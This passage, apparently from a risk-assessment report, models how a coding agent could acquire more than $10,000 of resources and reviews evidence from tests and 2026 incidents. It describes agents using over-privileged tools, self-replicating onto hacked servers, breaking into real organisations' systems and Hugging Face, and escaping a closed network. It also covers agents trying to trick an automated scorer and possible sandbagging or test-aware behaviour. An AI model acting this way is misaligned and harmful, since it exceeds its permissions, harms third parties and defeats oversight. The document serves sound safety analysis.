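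An 84.4% reduction in points doesn't imply a similar reduction in money, because the one permission left over might lead to the $40,000 key. An agent also performs many tasks in 30 days. If it can save a password during one task and use it during the next, its reach depends on the combined permissions for all its tasks. To get the full benefit, the company would have to erase the agent's files and memory between tasks and replace any credentials it had seen.

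### Which tools agents choose

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that many agents don't usually choose the least powerful tool that would do the job, which supports counting everything an agent could use. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more authority than it required. In one scenario, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks. The less powerful tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

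Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios while they still had a less powerful one to try. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, was 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after one weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

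Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of over-powerful tools. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but that model's rate of using over-powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For another model, the rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at the choice of tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

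For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models, for a total of 27,456 runs. They added a note to each tool's description giving its level of authority and a cost from 1 to 10. These notes reduced the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas notes about response times did not reduce it for any model. But most models still turned to a powerful tool after trying each of the others once, although a second try would have worked. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least authority had a larger effect, and raised one model's share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. They conclude that the notes are easy to add to enforced limits but can't replace them.

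Newer models may do better, and simulated tools leave out much of what happens in real use. Still, a temporary error can be enough to lead an agent to use a permission it should have left alone, even if it has no hidden goal. The reach calculation should therefore include every permission the agent has, even those the task doesn't require.

### Adding up the channels

After tracing the agent's reach, the company can convert it into a sum of money. For each channel that could supply the agent with resources, the analyst works out the most it could provide in 30 days:

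most from a channel = limit × number of periods + spending rate × delay

The second term allows for spending that continues until the limit takes effect. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's bound similarly allows for the time it takes to revoke a credential.

Suppose the company has closed the path from the build service to the password store. Three channels remain, with these illustrative limits:

| Channel | Limit | Periods | Spending before the limit acts | Most it could supply |
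|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's cloud key | $500 a month | 2 | $10 an hour for 24 hours | $1,240 |
| The build service's machines | $600 a month | 2 | None | $1,200 |
| An account for testing payments | $200 in total | 1 | None | $200 |

There are two periods because 30 days can span two calendar months. The total is $2,640, or $2,140 after subtracting the $500 the company allotted to the task, well below the $10,000 bound. If the path to the password store were still open, the other team's key would add at least $40,000.

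Adding the channels' limits together also accounts for an agent that combines several routes, a case the fault tree did not cover. The total includes reinvested earnings too, because earnings have to arrive through some channel, and that channel has a limit unless the company left it off the list.

The total also includes people who can release money. A manager who can release up to $5,000 without a second signature is a channel with that limit, which would raise the total to $7,140. Two such managers would raise it to $12,140, which exceeds the bound. A channel with no limit makes the total infinite. The open internet counts as such a channel unless the company can show how little the agent could earn or take there.

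### Adding up the agents

One agent with a $500 limit can't break the $10,000 bound, but 21 such agents together control $10,500. If they divert all of it from the tasks the company allotted it to and use it for some shared purpose, they break the bound without any agent exceeding its own limit.

With the channels in the table, it takes fewer agents. Each has its own cloud key, but they share the build machines and the payment account, so the analyst counts those only once. The most that n agents could control is

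$1,240 × n + $1,400

Six agents could control $8,840 and seven could control $10,080.

The agents can act together without communicating. If they are all copies of one model and download the same package, an instruction hidden in the package's documentation could redirect them all. This is a common-cause failure, and limiting messages between agents would not prevent it.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps. The company can limit combined spending fairly simply, by putting one cap on the account that pays for all the keys. A cap of $5,000 would apply to total spending whether the company ran seven agents or 700.

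Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible arrangement, in which an agent shares its budget with any sub-agents it creates and so can't gain more by delegating. The budget refills at a steady rate, and over any period the agents can use at most

starting balance + refill rate × time + approved top-ups

In their scheme, holding extra permissions uses up the budget, but the same arithmetic works for money. A budget that starts at $500 and refills by $10 a day allows at most $800 in 30 days, whichever day of the month the deployment begins. They have not yet built the system, and it depends on every route to a resource passing through the component that issues credentials, which they consider their most demanding assumption.

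All these totals hold only while the limits work. The fault tree has a single event, L, for the failure of a spending limit. With three channels, each of which could supply more than $10,000 if its limit failed, L becomes

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

The cut set {M, D, L} is then three cut sets, one for each limit. If the company puts a cap over all three channels, and C is the event that the cap fails, the equation becomes

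L = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)·C

Each of the three cut sets gains a fourth event, provided the cap doesn't depend on the same billing data as the limits beneath it.

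## Putting probabilities on the chains

A cap over all the spending limits adds an event to three of the coding agent's cut sets. The company can't tell from the cut sets alone whether that makes the top event a hundred times rarer or barely changes it. To find out, the analyst has to assign each basic event a probability and combine the probabilities. The arithmetic is simple but easy to misuse, because multiplying several small probabilities gives a very small number whether or not the events are independent.

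### Multiplying along a chain and adding across chains

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. When all the events in a cut set are independent, its probability is their product:

P(cut set) = P(event 1) × P(event 2) × … × P(event k)

The top event occurs if any cut set does, and its probability is never more than the sum:

P(top event) ≤ P(cut set 1) + P(cut set 2) + …

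The sum can be too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10% when every basic event has a probability below 0.1.

Suppose the company uses these illustrative figures for one 30-day deployment:

- M, the agent seeks or accepts outside resources: 0.1
- D, nobody notices and stops it in time: 0.05
- L, the spending limit is absent or fails: 0.01
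- H, a person hands the resources over: 0.02

The figures below are for the three configurations described earlier, with no open internet connection. The figure for the unlimited key includes only what the agent actually spends.

| Configuration | Calculation | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|
| No key | M·D·H = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Limited key | M·D·L + M·D·H = 0.00005 + 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
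| Unlimited key | M·D = 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

Giving the agent a limited key raises the risk by half, and removing the limit then multiplies it by 33. For the limited key, the sum is very close to the exact figure of 0.000149.

These probabilities are for a single deployment. If the company ran 1,000 independent deployments with a limited key, the chance that at least one would exceed the bound would be 1 − (1 − 0.00015)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

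Every probability in the calculation also has to cover the same period. For a failure that happens at a steady rate λ, the probability over a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. L needs more care, because a limit can be off for weeks before anybody notices. Suppose engineers switch it off by mistake about once in 1,000 days, and the company tests it every 20 days. A disabled limit then stays off for ten days on average, and the chance that it is off at a random moment is

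½ × λ × test interval = ½ × (1/1,000) × 20 = 0.01

With a test every 200 days, the chance would be nearly 10%.

The formula was designed for equipment such as backup batteries, which are needed at times unrelated to their condition. An agent that tries to overspend every hour will succeed if the limit is off at any time in the 30 days. The chance of that is about 4%, made up of a 1% chance that the limit is already off at the start and a 3% chance that someone switches it off later. This agent is therefore about four times as likely to overspend as one that tries once at a random time.

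### When one event makes another more likely

The company might have taken its figure of 0.05 for D from drills in which an agent overspent by accident and left an obvious trail. An agent that deliberately seeks resources may also hide what it is doing. The general rule for two events allows for this:

P(M and D) = P(M) × P(D given M)

Here "D given M" means the probability of D if M has happened. In a longer chain, each probability must be conditional on all the earlier events having happened.

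If an agent that seeks resources escapes notice half the time, the probability of D given M is 0.5. The figure for the limited key becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.0015, ten times the earlier figure. Over 1,000 deployments, the chance of at least one breach rises from 14% to 78%.

M covers accidents as well as deliberate attempts, so the truth could lie between these figures. Suppose that of the 10% of deployments in which M occurs, 8 percentage points are accidents, which escape notice 5% of the time, and 2 are deliberate attempts, which escape notice half the time. Then

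P(M and D) = 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014

The deliberate attempts are a fifth of the cases but account for over two-thirds of the risk. A company that estimated D from everything its staff had caught so far would be basing its estimate mostly on accidents.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets never gives too low an answer, even if the events are dependent, provided the probability of each cut set is right. But if the events within a cut set are dependent, multiplying their probabilities can give an answer that is far too low. In the extreme case, the second event always accompanies the first, so the second barrier provides no protection.

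*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, notes that most current models of AI risk assume independence, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". Part of the reason is the amount of work needed to account for dependence. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. The seven events in the coding agent's full tree form 21.

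### Common-cause failure

Suppose three barriers each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. The usual correction for shared causes is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from something that disables all the barriers at once. For n barriers that each fail with probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ

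If a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The second is less than one in a million. The shared tenth therefore makes the combined failure about 1,000 times more likely. A fourth barrier of the same kind would hardly help, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of barriers. The company would do better to reduce β, for example by running the limits and the alerts on different data and making different people responsible for them.

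The NASA handbook's examples are ordinary mistakes, such as workers installing several check valves backwards and not finding out because nobody tests them, or a maintenance crew leaving several valves in the wrong position. An engineer who copies one faulty configuration file to three spending limits makes the same kind of mistake. The analyst should give each shared cause that can be named its own event in the tree, as with the billing data that both the limit and the alert use, and let the beta factor cover the rest.

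Analysts estimate β for pumps and valves from records of how often similar parts have failed together. The company has no such records for barriers against an AI agent. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest trying a deliberately high value first, and doing a detailed analysis only if that value changes the top event's probability much.

With an AI agent, one shared cause is present in every chain. The same model faces all the barriers, and the skill that gets it past one may get it past the rest. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is far more capable than its tests suggested, in which case it defeats each of three barriers half the time. Otherwise it defeats each about 0.5% of the time. Averaged over both cases, each barrier still fails about 1% of the time, exactly as before. But the chance that all three fail is now

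0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00125

or one in 800. Almost all of that comes from the unlikely case in which the company has misjudged the model. Testing each barrier separately against the models it already has would not reveal the problem.

Very small results therefore deserve suspicion. Stamatelatos and colleagues call a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and say it generally means the analyst has missed a more likely way for the event to happen. An analyst can reach that figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of five barriers that each fail about 1.5% of the time.

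### A narrow interval around an uncertain estimate

A much larger calculation shows how assuming independence can affect the results of a whole model. A bow-tie diagram has a fault tree on its left, leading to the top event, and an event tree on its right, leading from that event to its possible consequences. A risk assessment posted in June 2026 used a bow-tie to estimate the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The median estimate was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

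The left side has six threats, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers. For the threat closest to the coding agent's top event, an AI that seeks power and accumulates resources, the most likely values are:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| The threat arises | 0.18 |
| Testing and safety audits fail | 0.5 |
| International governance fails | 0.55 |
| Controls on computing power fail | 0.4 |

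The product is about 0.02. The same calculation for all six threats gives a sum of 12.4%, close to the published median.

The analysts took these inputs from surveys, books and reports, few of which addressed the exact question they needed answered. They inferred the 18%, for example, from a survey whose respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction. They acknowledge that they inferred the figures for many of the barriers because no source states them. They gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of its 1,000 runs, a computer picked a random value for every input from its range and calculated the result.

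The interval is so narrow largely because the computer picked each of the 23 inputs independently. In almost every run, some inputs were high and others low, so their effects mostly cancelled out. The total would be 30% if the analysts had been too optimistic about everything and the high value were right for all 23 inputs, and 4% if the low values were right. One of the study's own checks also went outside the interval, when moving only the six starting probabilities to their low or high values changed the total to 8.2% or 17.9%.

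Some of the inputs describe the same barrier. Techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions appear under three of the threats, and the simulation drew a separate value each time, so the techniques could be strong against one threat and weak against another in the same run. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise coupling such inputs by drawing one value and using it wherever the same data apply.

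The study also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the total would be about 38%, with every input still at its most likely value. The analysts acknowledge that correlated failures could raise the risk, and they describe the narrow interval as a sign of the model's consistency. That description is fair, but a consistent model can still be inaccurate. The interval shows how much the result changes when the inputs vary separately within ranges that the analysts chose. It doesn't reflect the chance that the ranges are wrong, that the barriers fail together or that the list of threats is incomplete. A million runs would fix the ends of the interval more precisely but wouldn't reduce any of these uncertainties.

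The company can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it thinks that M, D and H could each be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product of 0.0001 is uncertain by a factor of about seven. If one mistaken belief about the model causes all three errors, the factor is 27, so the true figure could be 0.0027.

### What testing can support

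The company could try to replace guesses with tests. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a well-known rule of thumb: after n trials without a failure, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/n

300 trials without a failure support a figure of 1% for L, provided the trials are independent. If an engineer makes all 300 attempts to exceed the limit in one afternoon, they mainly test that afternoon's settings and are weak evidence about whether the limit will hold under next week's.

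Testing the top event directly is much harder. To support the figure of 0.00015, the company would need 20,000 deployments of 30 days each without a breach, which is more than 1,600 years of operation.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the 3/n rule, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the program separately, testing each version to a modest standard, and multiplying the failure rates. They rejected this because multiplying the rates requires the versions to fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and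 measuring how rarely they do so would take as long as testing the whole system. The coding agent's fault tree relies on the same multiplication. The company can measure L and H to within a per cent or two by testing, but it can get from those values to 0.00015 only by assuming how the events are related.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year. If an analyst knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again is about even. For repeated trials, if the analyst considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance of n more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which approaches one half as n grows. A company whose agent has behaved well for a month has modest grounds for confidence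 in the next month and very weak grounds for confidence in the next ten years. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the design of the system.

AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one way, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. With enough computing power, it could finish 20,000 deployments in a month. But all the copies would be the same model, and the tests would probably leave out the same things, such as real money or a determined attacker. If the model misbehaves only when those are present, every copy will pass the tests.

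The 3/n rule also fails when an attacker chooses the conditions, because it assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose one in 100,000 wordings of a planted instruction would make the coding agent seek money. If the company tries 3,000 random wordings, there is a 97% chance that none of them works. In that case, the company would correctly conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 wordings are dangerous. But an attacker can search for a wording that works and then use it repeatedly, so the rate among random wordings is a poor guide to M.

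The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised concerns about models that recognise evaluations and about developers who game them. If an agent could tell a test from real work and behaved well only in tests, it would produce a clean record however many tests the company ran. If the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is like this, those clean results can't lower that estimate. The company needs another kind of evidence, such as tests that the agent can't distinguish from its normal work.

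### Estimates from experts

Where neither records nor tests can supply a number, analysts in the nuclear industry ask specialists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this practice to AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. The companion work by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in which people use AI. The method has six steps:

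1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent the whole risk.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed and the damage.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change for a model with a given score.
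6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

In the fifth step, the experts estimate probabilities, such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI model could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them individually. To check that reviewers of the baseline figures were paying attention, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three.

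The coding agent's analyst could use the same kind of question for S, the event that the agent can make $10,000 online. If building a booking website is the hardest freelance job the model reliably completes, how likely is the model to make that much in 30 days? The answer would change with each new model, but the company could ask the experts about several levels of ability in advance and later look up the answer for the level a new model reaches.

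The method also handles dependence better than the bow-tie study does. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events change the probabilities of others. An attacker's skill, for example, can be a single node that affects several steps. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, the errors don't cancel out.

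Networks have drawbacks too. An event that depends on ten others, each of which either happens or doesn't, can need 1,024 separate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network can't contain a feedback loop. It therefore can't directly model an agent that earns money, uses it to rent more computing power and then earns more.

Expert time is scarce too. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one of the nine cyberattack models, and language models simulated experts for the other eight. On the same scenario, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the experts' and less uncertain, especially for more capable AI. A company that relied on language models could therefore be most overconfident about highly capable AI, where accurate estimates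 are most important.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge other limits. To keep the first version simple, they gave unmodelled routes a probability of zero. They also left out some dependencies, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack if it usually works. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and the third step doesn't carry over directly to loss of control, because there is no version of it without AI to use as a baseline. They note that one common cause could outweigh everything else in such a risk model. If developers' tests fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, perhaps because it is deliberately underperforming, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now. They published the numbers mainly so that other experts could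 identify points of disagreement.

### Treating the least certain events as certain

The company can avoid estimating the most doubtful probabilities by setting them to 1. This makes sense for M, since the company can't test for everything an outsider might plant or rule out that the agent behaves differently in tests. For S, the model either can or can't make $10,000 online in 30 days, so a probability of 0.1 expresses the analyst's uncertainty rather than how often the event occurs. If the analyst is wrong, the error affects every deployment of that model. Treating S as true removes the risk of that error, but the analysis then loses a barrier wherever the agent can reach the open internet.

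Setting each event in turn to certain and then to impossible also shows how much the result depends on it. Engineers call the first change the event's risk achievement worth and the second its risk reduction worth. For the limited key, which starts at 0.00015, the results are:

| Event | Assigned probability | Top event if this is certain | Top event if this is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0 |
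| D | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0 |
| L | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The result is most sensitive to the failure of L or H, the two barriers the company can most easily test. With M certain and D still at 0.05, the probability is 0.0015. It rises to 0.015 if D is 0.5 because the agent hides its activity, and to 0.03 if the company assumes that nobody will notice.

At that point the company may prefer to drop the probabilities and count the barriers that remain, as the nuclear single-failure test does. The count is cruder, but it doesn't imply knowledge that nobody has. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that there isn't the historical data on loss of control to support such scores. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose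 AI accepts estimates in words, numbers or a mixture, so a developer doesn't have to produce a figure to comply. The weakness of a count is that it treats a barrier that fails half the time the same as one that fails once in a thousand times.

Even with very uncertain inputs, the company can use the probabilities to compare configurations. The probability is M·D with an unlimited key and M·D·(L + H) with a limited one. Dividing the first by the second cancels M and D and leaves 1/(L + H), or about 33, whether the agent seeks resources in one deployment in ten or in all of them. The company can therefore estimate fairly well how much the spending limit reduces the probability without knowing how likely the agent is to seek resources, as long as L and H don't rise when the agent is trying to get around the limit.

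## What tests and incidents show about each step

The probabilities for the coding agent were illustrative, and the company would need evidence before relying on such figures. Most of that evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Researchers watched agents copy themselves to other machines or take more computing power than a task required. Then, in the summer of 2026, two leading AI developers discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

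The incidents are valuable because the tests give only limited evidence of how systems behave in real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. None scored high on external validity, which is how well results carry over beyond the test. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly.

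### Making $10,000 on the open internet (S)

The tests closest to S measure whether an agent can copy itself to another machine. To do this, the agent has to gain control of computing power, which counts towards the $10,000.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench divides replication into separate tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 families of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent tries would meet that standard, with a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. But an agent with 30 days can often try again, so the ten-try figure is relevant to S unless a failed try raises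 an alarm. A bigger problem is that a model might be able to do each task separately but not in sequence.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence. They told each of 32 AI systems, built mainly on models that anyone can download, to make a running copy of itself, without explaining how. Eleven succeeded. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, each system already had access to the machine that would hold the copy.

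Air and colleagues took away that advantage in tests published in May 2026. The agent had to break into a server and then get a working copy of a model running on it. The Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Left a working copy there |
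|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 33% of its runs, while GPT-5, released seven months earlier, never did. GPT-5.4 also refused in 46 of 82 runs. It is right to leave refusals out of S, because S concerns what the model can do, and its willingness belongs under M.

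Gaining control of the server matters more for a resource bound than leaving a copy, and even Claude Opus 4 gained control every time. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two processors the largest Qwen model needs costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 over 30 days. An agent that held three such machines for the whole period would exceed the $10,000 bound, and at the higher price two would be enough.

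The set-up made the break-in easy. Each server had a single simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally add. The agent was given its target, a server with the powerful processors needed to run a model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in real life would be finding such servers, which they didn't test. Distance didn't prevent copying in one run, in which a small Qwen model, after a single prompt, copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

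Real targets are sometimes no harder to break into than test targets. During tests that went wrong in 2026, Claude models got into the systems of several real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models used basic techniques and didn't need to find any complex flaw.

The evidence about money is thinner. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of getting funds to pay for one and failed, then got what it needed from a free email service instead. By the 3/n rule, one failure gives no useful upper limit on the success rate.

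A company that uses a recent model should therefore treat S as true wherever the agent can reach the open internet, unless it can show that the model couldn't take over two or three poorly protected servers in a month.

### Persuading someone to hand it over (H)

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on persuasion only "weakly plausible", but they based that rating on a few narrow studies of older systems.

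Given the donation study, it is unsafe to assume that people will recognize an improper request just because a machine wrote it. The study doesn't provide a value for H, because a manager who approves a budget, unlike a donor, is spending the company's money, may have to explain the decision later and can compare the request with what the project needs.

The number of requests may matter as much as how persuasive they are. Suppose a manager wrongly approves 2% of improper requests, and the agent makes one every day. The chance of at least one approval in 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If better arguments tripled the manager's error rate to 6%, the chance would be 84%. These figures assume that the manager judges each request independently. The error rate would fall if the manager grew suspicious and rise if they grew tired.

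The company can keep the probability of H close to 2% by allowing only one request per deployment. That low probability would come from the procedure for approving requests, not from managers being hard to persuade.

### Seeking resources outside the task (M)

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents take more than they need when nobody has told them to acquire anything. In one of their two settings, an agent ran an online service on a cluster of machines. When a surge of users slowed the service down, the agent could start more copies of it. Over half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to start too many. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all ten of their trials, so a test of ability alone would have scored them the same, but the Qwen model added too many every time and the Claude model never did.

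Zhang and colleagues also forbade the agents to use more of the cluster, a rule that conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. The share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini added copies fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still added them in every trial. So a model may use resources it has been told not to use, even if it takes no more than it needs.

Those were modest excesses by older models, inside a system that the agents had permission to manage. The incidents of 2026 went much further. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines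 were online.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. In July, it first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models kept describing what they saw as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When separate instances of Mythos 5 looked at the results of the model's actions one at a time, they judged 79% to come from real systems, while the model had clearly judged only 1% to be real during the incident.

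Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. A line in the coding agent's instructions could likewise become less effective over 30 days of work.

The incidents also show how much an estimate of M depends on the situation. Anthropic's first scan of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the problem in a simulation, using an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

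The lower figure is an average over many kinds of runs, while the higher ones apply when a model can't finish its task within its limits. Coding agents face that situation too, for instance when a test can't pass because a file is missing, so the company should plan for the higher figures.

Impossible tasks also contributed to the largest incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer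 worked so that they could trick it.

According to OpenAI, the agents collected other people's credentials and ran commands on 41 of the workers that power Hugging Face's dataset service. Their aim had nothing to do with money, but it led them to take control of someone else's computing power. A limit on each agent separately would not have contained this, because the agents shared what they found, including 14 working user credentials that one of them posted for the rest.

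These cases may exaggerate the risk from an ordinary coding agent. The exercises asked for hacking, both developers had turned off some of their usual safeguards, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. But the company has no good evidence for a value as low as the 0.1 it assumed for M, and it would be safer to set M to true.

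### A closed network that was open (N)

The company set N to false because the coding agent's network connection leads only to a package registry. Anthropic was similarly confident that its exercises had no internet access, because it and Irregular, the outside firm that built them, had misunderstood each other. Neither knew the machines were online until Anthropic reviewed the records in July. An analyst working from the intended design would have wrongly set N to false.

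OpenAI's network was initially closed, and its design was similar to the hypothetical company's. Agents got software from an internal package service instead of the internet. In May, some found flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the service in early July after a related compromise, but other agents found another way out within days. An agent's actions can therefore make N true during a deployment.

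The package service also makes the network an active barrier instead of a passive one, because the service has to reject every improper request. The company could keep the barrier passive by copying the packages the agent needs onto the test machine in advance and removing the connection to the registry.

If the company keeps the connection, it should try to reach outside addresses from the test machine before the deployment and every day during it. Anthropic says careful checks of all access routes could have exposed its own problem sooner. Such checks can find a misconfigured setting but not an unknown flaw in the package service, so N should go back into the tree as a basic event with a small probability.

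People sometimes make N true on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Noticing and stopping it in time (D)

The developers were slow to recognise what their agents had done:

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Gap |
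|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 at the earliest | At least six months |
| Earliest of the other Claude incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | At least 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Nine days |

In both Claude cases, the coding agent's 30-day deployment would have ended before anyone noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, and announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the 15 machines had already installed it.

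Noticing is also only part of D. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the package service offline and make repairs. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later, before its incident-response leaders understood how important the messages between agents were.

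The company's tree should allow for this kind of mistake. To stop the agent, an alert has to fire, somebody has to understand it, and somebody has to act on it. If each of these independently works 90% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with the 5% the company had assumed.

Speed matters too. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while the median time they cite for organisations to detect an intrusion is ten days. The coding agent could be even faster if it found another team's key.

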